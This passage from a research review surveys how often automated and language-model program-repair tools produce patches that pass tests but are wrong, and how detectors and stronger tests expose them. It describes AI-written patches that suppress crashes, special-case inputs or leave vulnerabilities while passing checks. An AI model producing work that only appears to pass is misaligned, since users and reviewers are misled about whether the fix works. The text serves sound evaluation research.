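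The students overfitted too. They could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and each time they learned how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not what the tests were. Their final versions often failed held-out tests, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the students' fixes and the tools' patches. The students were beginners graded on the number of tests passed, so the result is weak evidence about professional developers. In the study by Qi and colleagues, the developers' versions gave the right output on the new tests that exposed the tools' wrong patches.

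### Real Java bugs

Student programs allow tens of thousands of controlled repair attempts, but they are much simpler than most software in use. *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (Motwani, Soto and colleagues, 2020) therefore applied the same method to 357 bugs from five Java projects in Defects4J. It added two tools that draw on human fixes. Par applies 12 templates for common repairs, and SimFix adapts similar code from the same project, using patterns from past patches. SimFix ran once on each bug, and the other tools ran 20 times with a limit of four hours per attempt.

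The researchers created the held-out tests by running a test generator called EvoSuite on the developers' fixed code and recording that code's output as the expected result. They kept only the bugs for which these tests ran every line of the methods the developers had changed and at least 80% of the surrounding classes. This left 71 of the 106 bugs that at least one tool had patched.

| Tool | Bugs patched, of 357 | Patches that passed all held-out tests |
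|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 49 (13.7%) | 24.3% |
| Par | 38 (10.6%) | 13.8% |
| SimFix | 68 (19.0%) | 46.1% |
| TrpAutoRepair | 44 (12.3%) | 19.5% |

On average, the patched programs passed about 96% of the held-out tests, while the unpatched programs passed 98.3%. The unpatched rate was high because a typical bug affects only a small part of a large program. Even when the researchers considered only each tool's best patch for each bug, 39 of 137 patches (28%) broke more tests than they fixed.

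Larger test suites again led to better patches, but the effect was tiny, at most 0.03 percentage points per additional test. Higher coverage (the share of the code's statements that the tests run) was associated with slightly worse patches for three of the four tools. A test can run a statement without checking whether the result is right. Smith and colleagues had used the number of tests as a stand-in for coverage, so their result does not show that coverage itself helps.

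Held-out tests miss some faults, so they can understate overfitting. Tests taken from the developers' fix can also reject correct patches and so overstate it, although Motwani and colleagues argue that their method can only understate it. SimFix's figure may also include patches that were not plausible, because its released version keeps patches that pass at least one of the originally failing tests.

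### Formal specifications

Even held-out tests miss some inputs. Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues used formal specifications instead in *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods* (2021). A specification for the median program could require that the answer be one of the three inputs, with at most one input below it and at most one above it. A verification tool then tries to prove that the code meets this condition for every allowed input. For his dissertation, *Test Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2021), Nilizadeh assembled 597 buggy Java programs with full formal specifications.

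About 41% of the patches from seven repair tools were wrong by this standard. That share is much lower than in the other studies, even though the check is stricter. The programs probably explain much of the difference, because each had exactly one bug. The tools and the tests that guided them may also explain much of it. The study also found that patches could change a program's complexity or introduce numeric problems.

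Zemín, Godio and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic result in *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*. They used Pex, which searches for inputs that violate a program's specification, to check four tools' patches for the student programs from Smith and colleagues' study. The tools were significantly more likely to accept a wrong patch than to produce a correct one, and Pex found faults in some patches that had passed held-out tests. Guiding the tools with about 100 or 1,000 tests reduced overfitting but yielded few new correct repairs. Pex can miss faults, so more of the patches may be wrong than the study found.

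A proof against a specification is the strongest of these checks, but it is only as reliable as the specification, and few real programs have one. Smith and colleagues noted that in March 2014, only 43 of the 4,685 Python-related packages in Debian Linux depended on the most popular Python library for writing contracts, a form of specification. The method therefore works best on small programs that researchers have specified themselves.

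### What carries over to language-model tools

Incomplete tests remain a problem for newer repair systems. *A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair* (2023) describes an additional phase after testing, in which detectors try to filter out overfitting patches. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) reports good benchmark results for a repair system that uses language models, but on closer inspection neither that system nor the others in the comparison worked on realistic bugs from industry. A benchmark score is also still meaningless if the test harness can count a crash as a pass.

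The old error rates don't carry over to language models. GenProg could only rearrange the program's existing code, and a study of more than 7,000 human changes, cited by Qi and colleagues, found that only 3% to 17% could be built from existing lines. A language model can write new code, and it needs far fewer candidates. Agentless generates at most 40 per issue, while GenProg's search space seems to have contained tens of thousands.

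The tasks have also changed. The student-program rates are for single functions of a few lines, while a coding agent may have to find the fault in a large repository and edit several files. GenProg worked on large programs, but a person had to specify which file to change. It also started from a failing test rather than a description of the bug, so its wrong patches could not have come from misreading a description.

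## How often are accepted patches from language-model tools wrong?

Most audits from 2025 and 2026 found that about 8% to 46% of the language-model tools' patches that passed automatic checks were wrong. That is well below the roughly 90% that Qi and colleagues found for GenProg and similar tools in 2015. Much of the variation among the recent audits comes from how they judged correctness. An auditor needs a stricter standard than the tests a patch has already passed, such as a larger set of tests, the developers' own fix or a person's judgment, and these standards produce different results even for the same patches.

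### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

In a 2025 study, Wang and colleagues, who found the fault in CodeStory's patch for `Point2D`, examined all 877 plausible patches that three leading tools of the time had produced for SWE-bench Verified. CodeStory produced 311 of them, LearnByInteract 301 and OpenHands 265. The tools resolved 53% to 62% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The researchers first ran every existing test file in each repository, not just the few that SWE-bench uses. They ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on trailing spaces, and repeated the relevant tests 20 times on the reference patch to rule out any that fail at random. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference patch passed. For example, one of CodeStory's patches for Django encoded session data in a way that was incompatible with the existing decoding function.

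This figure is hard to dispute, because the projects' own tests reject these patches. But it counts only patches that break behaviour someone had already written a test for. To look beyond those tests, the researchers used PatchDiff. It finds functions that call the code changed by either patch, shows a language model (GPT-4o-mini) both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It then runs each test 20 times on both patches and keeps it only if it always passes on one and fails at least once on the other.

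PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 broke existing behaviour, 6 fixed only part of the problem, 3 added harmful changes unrelated to the issue, and 2 contained plain coding errors, such as a reference to an undefined exception type.

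In most of the undecided cases, the issue didn't specify how the fix should behave. In one, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file because its `canvas` attribute could not be stored. The user asked only for the error to go away. CodeStory's patch sets `canvas` to nothing when saving and leaves it empty after loading, which is a common way to handle such errors. The developers' fix keeps `canvas` available after loading.

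### How 22 wrong patches become an estimate of 11%

Wang and colleagues extrapolate from the inspected patches to all 877:

1. Of the 77 inspected patches, 28.6% were wrong. If the same share holds for all 260 patches that behaved differently, about 74 of them are wrong.
2. Of the 68 patches that failed the wider developer tests, PatchDiff had also flagged 45. The remaining 23 are wrong too.
3. Together this makes about 97 wrong patches, or 11% of 877.

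By this estimate, the tools' published scores were about 6 percentage points too high on average. Half of the 22 wrong patches had already failed the developer tests, so another approach is to count all 68 patches that failed those tests as wrong and extrapolate only to the rest. This gives about 12%.

The estimate assumes that the 77 patches are typical of the 260. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 8% to 14%. A bigger assumption is that none of the undecided patches is wrong; if all of them were, the total would be about 31%. The estimate also treats a patch as right if neither PatchDiff nor the developer tests found a problem, although PatchDiff relied on a small model from 2024 and tried at most ten functions per patch. The true share is therefore more likely above 11% than below it.

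### Writing stronger tests

PatchDiff needs a new comparison for every patch, while a better test suite takes more work at first but can then check any number of patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write additional tests in two stages for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They ran these tests on 11,041 plausible patches from the top 30 systems on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025.

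The first stage is meant to ensure that the tests run the relevant code. The model receives the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes more tests. It then looks for tests that require incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes them more general. Next, a program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes tests for any that no test has run.

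A test can run a line without checking its result, so the second stage looks for weaknesses in the new tests. The model writes altered versions of the reference patch that contain subtle faults but still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference patch. If a faulty version passes the new tests, the model writes a test that catches it. If a version that behaves correctly fails a test, the model loosens that test.

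The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%). In 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one accepted patch failed. The leading system, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell from 77.4% to 65.4% but moved into first place. Among the top five systems, the share of rejected patches ranged from about 16% to 21%.

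Most of the effect came from asking a model for more tests. These initial tests alone lowered the average score by 10.3 percentage points. Covering the unexecuted lines increased the drop to 11.3 points, and the second stage increased it to 14.6. But UTBoost, an earlier tool that also uses language models to generate tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches (1.0%), in 10 tasks. An audit may therefore find few wrong patches only because its tests are weak.

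#### Were the new tests fair?

Tests that a model writes with access to the reference patch can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks in which at least one test still required something specific to the reference patch, despite steps to prevent this. They corrected these tests, and the 19.8% figure comes from the corrected version. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, at least 15% of the accepted ones. Nearly a quarter of all rejections come from the 53 tasks, so the 19.8% figure depends partly on how well the researchers corrected the tests.

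Even some of the rejections that Yu and colleagues consider clear are open to argument. One Django issue was a request to change how the program passes a database password to PostgreSQL. The developers' version converts the password to text before putting it in an environment variable, which can only hold text. Twenty-five patches omit this conversion, so they work for ordinary passwords but fail if the password is stored as a number. *SWE-ABS* counts all 25 as wrong, but the request was for a restructuring, and a reader could reasonably consider numeric passwords outside its scope.

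The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They gave every patch an error category, so the breakdown doesn't show how many rejections were mistaken.

The measured rate also depends on which model writes the tests. On 50 randomly chosen tasks, tests from GPT-5 lowered the average score by 19.4 points, compared with 15.9 points for tests from the open-weight model GLM-4.7.

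Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. The best system at the time passed only 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but when Yu and colleagues applied the same procedure to 150 of those tasks, the average score still fell by 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

### Judging patches one by one

Tests can reject a patch only for behaviour they exercise, while a reader can in principle notice any fault but has to decide what the program should have done. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied patches that GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for 832 Java bugs from Defects4J. Each model received the faulty functions, usually with some tests, and had one attempt per prompt. The models could not run anything. Depending on the model and the prompt, 21.0% to 55.9% of the patches passed the developers' tests.

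In a September 2026 study, two of the researchers read a sample of 812 patches and compared them with the developers' fixes. The study reports "repair hallucinations" in 72.7% of them. That figure includes patches that didn't compile or failed the tests, so it isn't the share of accepted patches that were wrong. Only about 16% of the faulty patches passed every test. The percentages imply that about 319 of the 812 patches passed and that about 97 of those (30%) were wrong. These figures are slightly imprecise because some of the 812 entries refer to the same patch.

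One of these patches was for a charting library in which copying an empty time series caused an error. The developers replaced the copying method with one that duplicates the underlying data. Claude's patch keeps the old method and adds a special case for an empty series. The readers classed it as overfitted because it avoids the error without implementing the intended kind of copy. This standard is stricter than the one Wang and colleagues used, because a patch can count as wrong for departing from the developers' intended repair even if nobody has shown an input on which it behaves incorrectly. The 30% may therefore include some patches that a user would find acceptable.

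*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents by reinforcement learning. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made eight attempts at each of 512 tasks, producing 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests. Two much stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then judged each patch. A patch counted as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a script confirmed the fault by giving the same output for the original code and the reference patch, but a different output for the patch being judged.

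By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong in November 2026. Another 37.3% remained undetermined because the two models did not both classify them as correct. The wrong patches were spread across many tasks, with at least one in 224 of the 432 tasks that had a passing patch.

The rule detects only regressions. It would count CodeStory's `Point2D` patch as wrong, because the original code and the developers' patch both raise an error on an input where CodeStory's patch doesn't. It would miss a patch that special-cased one `kernS` formula, because the original code and the reference patch already behave differently on the formulas that such a patch fails to fix. The true share could therefore be higher than 26.1%. But when two of the researchers checked 15 of the supposedly wrong patches without knowing the verdicts, one agreed that only 10 were wrong and the other that only 12 were.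 If these proportions held for all the supposedly wrong patches, the confirmed share would be 17% to 21%, although a sample of 15 is too small to rely on.

These results for ordinary bugs are similar to those of Ahmed and colleagues, who found that 22% to 33% of patches accepted by a model-written test failed the developers' tests.

### Vulnerability repair

Security repairs usually start from an exploit, an input that makes the program crash or do something it should not. An automatic check then accepts a patch if the program compiles, the exploit no longer works and the existing tests still pass. The exploit serves as a weak reproduction test, because a patch can stop a crash at any point between the original mistake and the place where the program fails. For example, if a malformed file causes an endless loop, limiting the loop to 1,000 iterations would stop it without correcting the mistake,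 and might cut off valid files that need more.

The best evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams had to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java programs without human help. The organizers had placed 63 vulnerabilities in the code, most of them artificial but modelled on past ones.

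Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran two simpler tools on the same 63 vulnerabilities under laboratory conditions. One was an August 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The other was MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches the code and writes patches, taken from the winning team's system and run here with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each vulnerability, they gave each tool a working exploit and the crash report, and ran it three times. Two experts then read the patches that passed the automatic checks.

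Claude Code's patches were wrong in 20 of 53 cases (37.7%) and MultiRetrieval's in 26 of 57 (45.6%). Each case appears to be a vulnerability rather than a single patch, because the 20 wrong cases and the 33 vulnerabilities Claude Code correctly repaired add up to 53. A vulnerability seems to count as repaired if any of the three runs produced a correct patch, so the share of individual patches that were wrong may differ.

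The experts found several kinds of error:

- Some patches suppressed the crash and left its cause in place, for example by adding a fixed limit to an endless loop.
- Others closed only one route to the fault. One patch for a PDF library tightened the settings of its XML parser but omitted a critical one.
- Some changed what the program does. A patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of images. Another, for a library that unpacks archives, rewrote relative links as absolute ones when it should only have checked them.
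- A few introduced new faults, such as a memory leak from deleting the line that released the memory.

Some repairs also required specialist knowledge. Patches for the network analyser Wireshark confused the length a packet declares with the length the program has verified.

#### The competing systems

Not all seven competing systems did better than the two simple tools. The table shows the patches that counted in the final, excluding duplicates. The numbers of correct patches are calculated from the published accuracy rates.

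| Team | Patches submitted | Correct | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (winner) | 37 | 31 | 16% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 21% |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 68% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 77% |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 0% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 67% |

Of the 202 patches, 103 were wrong, but 89 of those came from Theori and Fuzzing Brain. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the 89 to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, which probably happened because the systems generated patches in parallel without removing near-duplicates. The scoring also gave teams little reason to hold back doubtful patches. A system with 50% accuracy on a challenge lost only 6% of its points there, and one with 40% accuracy lost 13%.

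Shellphish's perfect record covers only 11 patches. Its system tested each patched program on automatically generated inputs for five minutes and waited at least an hour before choosing what to submit. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Shellphish did so well because of this strict filtering and the particular vulnerabilities it patched, rather than because it had found a general solution to the problem of wrong patches.

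The competition's rates are not directly comparable with those of Claude Code and MultiRetrieval. The organizers tested each patch against exploits from all the teams, while the laboratory study used the exploits given to the tools and the experts' reading of the patches. The competitors also had to find the vulnerabilities themselves and could choose which patches to submit. Several of the study's authors belong to Team Atlanta, but the submission counts come from the organizers' database.

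#### Patches that work but remain insecure

A patch can also pass ordinary tests and leave a program open to attack, because such tests rarely include hostile inputs. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks. The agents had to repair a known vulnerability in 65 tasks and write a secure version of insecure code in the other 85. All frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Of the 1,030 runs that produced valid output, 252 passed the functional checks but triggered an automatic security warning. Manual review confirmed that 170 of these were insecure.

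In 82 of the 170 cases (48%), the agent left out a protection that the task required. In 52 cases (31%) it created a new vulnerability, and in 36 (21%) it added a defence that an attacker could bypass. In one task, the program built a system command from outside input, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but the program still ran the command in the same unsafe way. The patch passed because the available tests used only harmless inputs.

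The 170 cases are 16.5% of all 1,030 runs, but the share among outputs that passed the functional checks must be higher, because some outputs failed them. The researchers also chose later tasks to find kinds of failure they had seen too rarely, and they reviewed only outputs that had triggered a warning. The September 2026 study is therefore good evidence of how such patches go wrong, but not of how often current tools produce them.

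### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject correct patches, as OpenAI found when it audited difficult tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in 2026 after auditing that benchmark too.

For the second audit, OpenAI used an automatic filter to select 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 in the public set. Agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This process marked 200 tasks (27.4% of the full set) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and marked 249 as broken (34.1% of the full set). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

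Most of the flaw categories, including overly strict tests and misleading descriptions, put the solver at a disadvantage. Tests that checked too little were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. *SWE-ABS*, by contrast, found previously accepted patches to be wrong in half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in a comparable share of its sample from SWE-Bench Pro. The two audits used different methods, but part of the gap may arise because a missing test is harder to notice than an unfair one, which produces a failed solution that someone can examine.

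The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The model with the top score fails only 19.7% of the tasks, so if 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, broken tasks must account for at least 8 to 14 points of its score. On those tasks, it may have guessed an unstated requirement, reproduced the developers' fix from memory, or written an incomplete patch that passed because the tests checked too little.

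Unfair tests are even more common in SWE-Gym, whose tasks had gone through less screening. Zhang and colleagues had two models look for tests that require something mentioned in neither the issue nor the repository. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), a model confirmed the problem by writing a different fix that followed the issue but failed the tests. A language model also judged whether these alternative fixes were reasonable, but two human reviewers examined a sample of 45 suspect checks and agreed that in 33 of them the issue and the repository left the required detail open.

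Tests that reject correct fixes can make a tool look less capable than it is. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that Qwen3.5-9B never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For one task, the researchers added a sentence stating the missing requirement to the issue. The model then solved the task in seven of eight attempts, up from none of eight.

Wrong patches that pass the tests raise a benchmark score, and correct patches that fail lower it. These errors can offset each other, so the score may be roughly right even if many individual verdicts are wrong. They don't offset each other in the share of accepted patches that are wrong, because both increase it.

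### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The table lists the results with the year or month of each study and the standard it used.

| Study | Who wrote the patches | What counted as wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Three agents on SWE-bench Verified | Failing the projects' other tests | 68 of 877 (7.8%) |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | The same agents | Hand inspection of a sample, extrapolated | About 11% of 877 |
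| UTBoost's tests, run by Yu and colleagues, March 2026 | 30 leaderboard systems on SWE-bench Verified | Failing additional tests | 105 of 11,041 (1.0%) |
| Yu and colleagues, March 2026 | The same 30 systems | Failing the *SWE-ABS* tests | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) |
| Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Defects4J | Departing from the intended repair, according to two readers | About 97 of 319 (30%) |
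| Zhang and colleagues, November 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-Gym | A regression that two models and a script confirm | 26.1% of 1,854 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Code on the AI Cyber Challenge | Experts' reading | 20 of 53 (37.7%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | MultiRetrieval on the AI Cyber Challenge | Experts' reading | 26 of 57 (45.6%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Seven competing systems, August 2025 | The competition's scoring | 103 of 202 submitted (51%) |
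| Bai and colleagues, September 2026 | Seven frameworks with GPT-4o-mini | Manual review of security warnings | 170 of 1,030 runs, share of accepted patches unknown |

An average of these numbers would not describe any real group of patches. The denominators count different things, including patches, distinct patches, vulnerabilities and complete runs. The standards also differ, and the two sets of extra tests in the table give 1.0% and 19.8% for the same patches. The audits treat doubtful cases differently too. Wang and colleagues left 51 of 77 patches undecided, while Cai and colleagues discussed each disagreement until they had a final label.

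Pooling the patches would be no better. *SWE-ABS* examined 11,041 patches, more than all the other audits combined, so its result would largely determine the pooled rate. Those patches are also less informative than their number suggests, because they are solutions to the same 500 tasks. In the Django password task, a single new test determines the verdict on 25 of them. Wang and colleagues drew on the same 500 tasks, so their result is not fully independent of that of *SWE-ABS*.

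The tools and tasks differ too. Qwen3.5-9B is far weaker than the systems at the top of a leaderboard, which by itself should raise the share of its accepted patches that are wrong. Checking that an exploit no longer works also lets through more kinds of wrong patch than running the test suite of a mature Python project.

The audit that most resembles a reader's own case is therefore the best guide to what to expect from a tool. For coding agents of 2024 and 2025 on well-tested Python projects, a plausible share of wrong patches is roughly 10% to 20%. For patches that a simple agent wrote to stop an exploit, more than a third may be wrong. None of these audits measured whether a project's maintainers would have accepted the patches, which depends on more than correct behaviour.

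The audits in the table don't cover patches from frontier models released since mid-2026. These models solve more tasks, which should lower the share of accepted patches that are wrong on any fixed set of bugs. In the selection argument's worked example, that share falls from 13% to about 2% if the proportion of correct candidate patches rises from 50% to 90%. The actual drop may be smaller, because a stronger model's wrong patches may pass the tests more often and users tend to give stronger models harder tasks.

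## Can wrong patches be detected without a human reader?

Automatic detectors can catch many wrong patches, but the most reliable ones compare a patch with the developers' own fix, which does not exist when a tool repairs a new bug. Detectors that work without that fix tend either to miss many wrong patches or to reject many correct ones.

A detector is a program that predicts whether a patch that passes the tests is correct. It can accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one, and judging it requires both error rates, since a detector that rejects everything catches every wrong patch but keeps no correct ones. Rejecting 70% of patches at random catches, on average, 70% of the wrong ones and keeps 30% of the correct ones. These two shares add up to 100% at any random rejection rate, so a useful detector's shares must add up to more than 100%.

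### Comparing a patch with the developers' fix

In Defects4J, the collection of Java bugs, a function called `toBoolean` converts words such as "yes" and "true" into truth values. It crashed on "tru" because the code for three-letter words ran on into the code for four-letter words, which looks for a fourth letter. The developers fixed this by ending the three-letter part with `return false`. The repair tool Nopol changed a condition instead:

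```java
if (ch == 'Y')       // before: the first letter is a capital Y
if (str != null)     // Nopol's patch: always true at this point
```

The next lines return true if the second and third letters are "es". The patched function correctly returns false for "tru", so it passes the tests, but it now returns true for any three-character text ending in "es".

Xin and Reiss (2017), in *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation*, built a detector called DiffTGen that exposed this fault in under four minutes. It works in three steps:

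1. It finds the places where the buggy and patched programs would take different paths, and marks them with dummy statements.
2. A test generator searches for inputs that reach a dummy statement. Here it found the text "@es".
3. DiffTGen runs both programs on the input. If the results differ, it runs the developers' fixed program to find out which is right. For "@es", the buggy program returned false, the patched program true and the developers' program false, so the patch is wrong.

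Xin and Reiss ran DiffTGen on 89 patches from four early repair tools. They judged 10 correct because the code clearly matched the developers' fix, and treated the other 79 as probably wrong. DiffTGen exposed faults in 39 of the 79 (49%) and rejected none of the 10. Some of the remaining 40 may be correct patches that the developers would have written differently. DiffTGen missed others because no generated input exposed the fault. For 17 of the 89 patches, the generator never produced a test that ran the changed code in a way that mattered.

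Random testing with ground truth is simpler. As in the study by Motwani and colleagues, it uses the outputs of the developers' fixed program as the expected results of the generated tests, and it rejects any patch that gives a different output. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* applied this method to 638 patches from 14 repair tools, using almost 4.5 million generated tests. Earlier researchers had labelled 381 of the patches wrong and 257 correct. The tests exposed 274 of the 381 wrong patches (72%), while DiffTGen exposed 143 (38%). As Wu and colleagues point out, the two methods had different time limits and handled errors differently, so the results don't show which part of the design caused the gap.

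The tests also rejected 16 of the 257 patches labeled correct. The researchers examined these 16 and found that ten were wrong and six were correct. The method therefore wrongly rejected 6 of 247 correct patches (about 2%), while the human labelers had wrongly approved at least 10 of 257 (about 4%). The six false alarms came partly from inputs that the function was never meant to receive and partly from flaws or shortcuts in the developers' fixes.

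PatchDiff and *SWE-ABS*, which the previous section describes, also rely on the developers' fix.

### Why a new bug has no reference

A program can generate thousands of test inputs, but it can't easily determine the right output for each one. The buggy program can't serve as a reference. On two inputs, CodeStory's patch for `Point2D` replaced an error with a point, which fixed the bug on one input and introduced a new fault on the other. A detector that has only the buggy and patched programs finds the same change in both cases, so it needs another source of information to tell the fix from the new fault.

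In a benchmark, researchers can use the developers' fix to determine whether a patch is correct, because they collect bugs that have already been fixed. In live maintenance, a team with a trusted fix would install it and not need the tool's patch. Xin and Reiss accept that a person would generally have to take the fixed program's place. Wu and colleagues recommend that studies using the developers' fix describe their results as a benchmark audit, not as the accuracy users can expect.

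Without a known correct patch for comparison, a detector has to rely on an assumption about how correct patches differ from wrong ones. Researchers have tried assuming that a correct patch causes no new crashes, that it barely changes how the program runs on tests it already passed, or that it resembles past correct patches. More recent systems have a language model write tests from the issue report.

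### Crashes and memory errors

A program should not crash or misuse memory, whatever its purpose. *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) presents Opad, a detector built on this principle. Opad uses a fuzzer to make random changes to existing test inputs, then runs the buggy and patched programs on the new inputs. It rejects the patch if some input crashes only the patched program, or if the patched program leaks more memory or makes more memory errors than the buggy one. The comparison is necessary because large programs contain other bugs, which a correct patch leaves in place.

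Opad caught 321 of 427 wrong patches (75%) that GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR had produced for 45 bugs in large C programs. Many patches from such tools delete code, including safety checks, so they may often cause memory errors. But Opad increased the number of bugs that SPR fixed correctly only from 11 to 12. A filter helps a search tool find a correct patch only if the search space contains one and the filter removes every wrong patch that the tool finds before it.

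Opad can also reject a correct patch. Wu and colleagues mention one that fixed its target bug but triggered an unrelated defect that no test or user had exposed.

Opad's success depends on the programming language. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) adapted Opad to Java, which prevents most memory errors by design. The adapted version caught none of 110 wrong patches, and only 3 when given more test inputs. Opad's approach would also miss CodeStory's `Point2D` patch, because it returns a wrong value where the program used to raise an error.

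### Changes in execution

Xiong and colleagues' own detector, PATCH-SIM, compares how tests run before and after the patch. A correct patch should change the runs of the failing tests, since they exposed the bug, and leave the runs of the passing tests much as they were. PATCH-SIM records the order in which each test executes the program's statements, and measures the change as

distance = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer run)

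The common subsequence consists of statements that appear in both runs in the same order. If a test executed 100 statements before the patch and executes 80 of them in the same order after it, the distance is 0.2. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the distance for any passing test reaches 0.25, or if the largest distance for a passing test is at least as large as the average for the failing tests.

One of the wrong patches was for a charting library that crashed when it drew a chart without data. The tool jKali made the drawing function return immediately, so it never draws anything. The project's tests only check that drawing causes no error, so they all pass. But a passing test that used to draw a chart now skips nearly all of the drawing code, so PATCH-SIM can reject the patch.

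PATCH-SIM can also use newly generated inputs whose correct output is unknown. It labels each new input as passing or failing, based on the result of the existing test with the most similar run. Adding these inputs raised the number of wrong patches it detected from 54 to 62 of 110 (56%), and it kept all 29 correct patches.

The detector did less well on patches by human developers, wrongly rejecting 16 of 194 (8%). All 16 had substantially changed which statements the passing tests execute. In ten cases, the program behaved almost the same as before but executed different code, such as another method that does the same job. These results are consistent with the detector rejecting none of the 29 correct generated patches, because a detector that rejects up to about 10% of correct patches could still reject none in such a small sample.

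A detector can catch more than half of the wrong patches and still make a repair tool worse. Wu and colleagues summarize an experiment by Song and Oh (2025), who ran PATCH-SIM and their own detector, PRISM, on ranked lists of patches from ten repair tools. A correct patch came first on 176 lists before filtering, on 127 after filtering with PATCH-SIM, and on 185 after filtering with PRISM. PATCH-SIM had evidently discarded many of the correct patches at the top of the lists. PRISM also reduced the total number of patches someone would have to read to find the first correct ones, from 609 to 537.

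### Classifiers trained on past patches

A learned classifier can label a patch correct or wrong without running the program. Its developers collect patches that people have already labelled, turn the code before and after each patch into numbers, and train a model to predict the label. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of turning code into numbers: hand-chosen features, a sequence of words and symbols, a tree of the code's grammar, and a graph that also includes how data and control move through the program. On 2,274 patches for Defects4J bugs, the best model of each kind was right 80% to 84% of the time, with graphs slightly ahead.

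Trivial edits to code can change the predictions of many such models. Renaming a variable, for example, doesn't affect what a program does, but it changes the numbers that the classifier receives. Zhang and colleagues designed *ComPass* to reduce this problem. They first rewrote nearly half a million code snippets using 18 rules that preserve meaning, such as renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another. They then trained a language model called BERT to give similar numbers to versions of the same snippet and different numbers to unrelated code, a technique called contrastive learning. Finally, they trained the model on the labelled patches and rewritten versions of them.

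*ComPass* correctly classified 88.35% of the same number of Defects4J patches, with a precision of 87.50% and a recall of 88.69%. Together, these figures imply that roughly half of the patches were correct and that *ComPass* misjudged 11% to 12% of both the correct and the wrong ones. The share of wrong patches caught and the share of correct patches kept would then add up to about 177%, which is higher than for any other detector so far. However, the result applies to patches much like those in the training data, and users need to judge patches from newer tools.

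### New kinds of patch

Most repair tools in earlier studies stopped at the first patch that passed the tests, and most patch collections covered the same few hundred bugs from an older version of Defects4J. *Attention* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), by a different group from Opad's developers, therefore tested existing detectors on patches from PraPR, a tool that changes compiled Java code in small ways, quickly enough to try every patch in its search space. PraPR produced 1,988 plausible patches for old and new Defects4J bugs, of which the researchers judged 83 correct and 1,905 wrong.

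Some detectors relied on correct patches resembling the buggy code more closely than wrong ones do, which was no longer true in the new set. Learned classifiers had overfitted to the older patches, much as a repair tool overfits to its tests. Detectors that run the program did better overall, but worse on complicated changes. Wu and colleagues report that PATCH-SIM caught 210 of the 493 wrong patches it could process (43%) and rejected 3 of 10 correct ones. Ten correct patches are too few to give a reliable rate, but in the original evaluation PATCH-SIM kept all 29.

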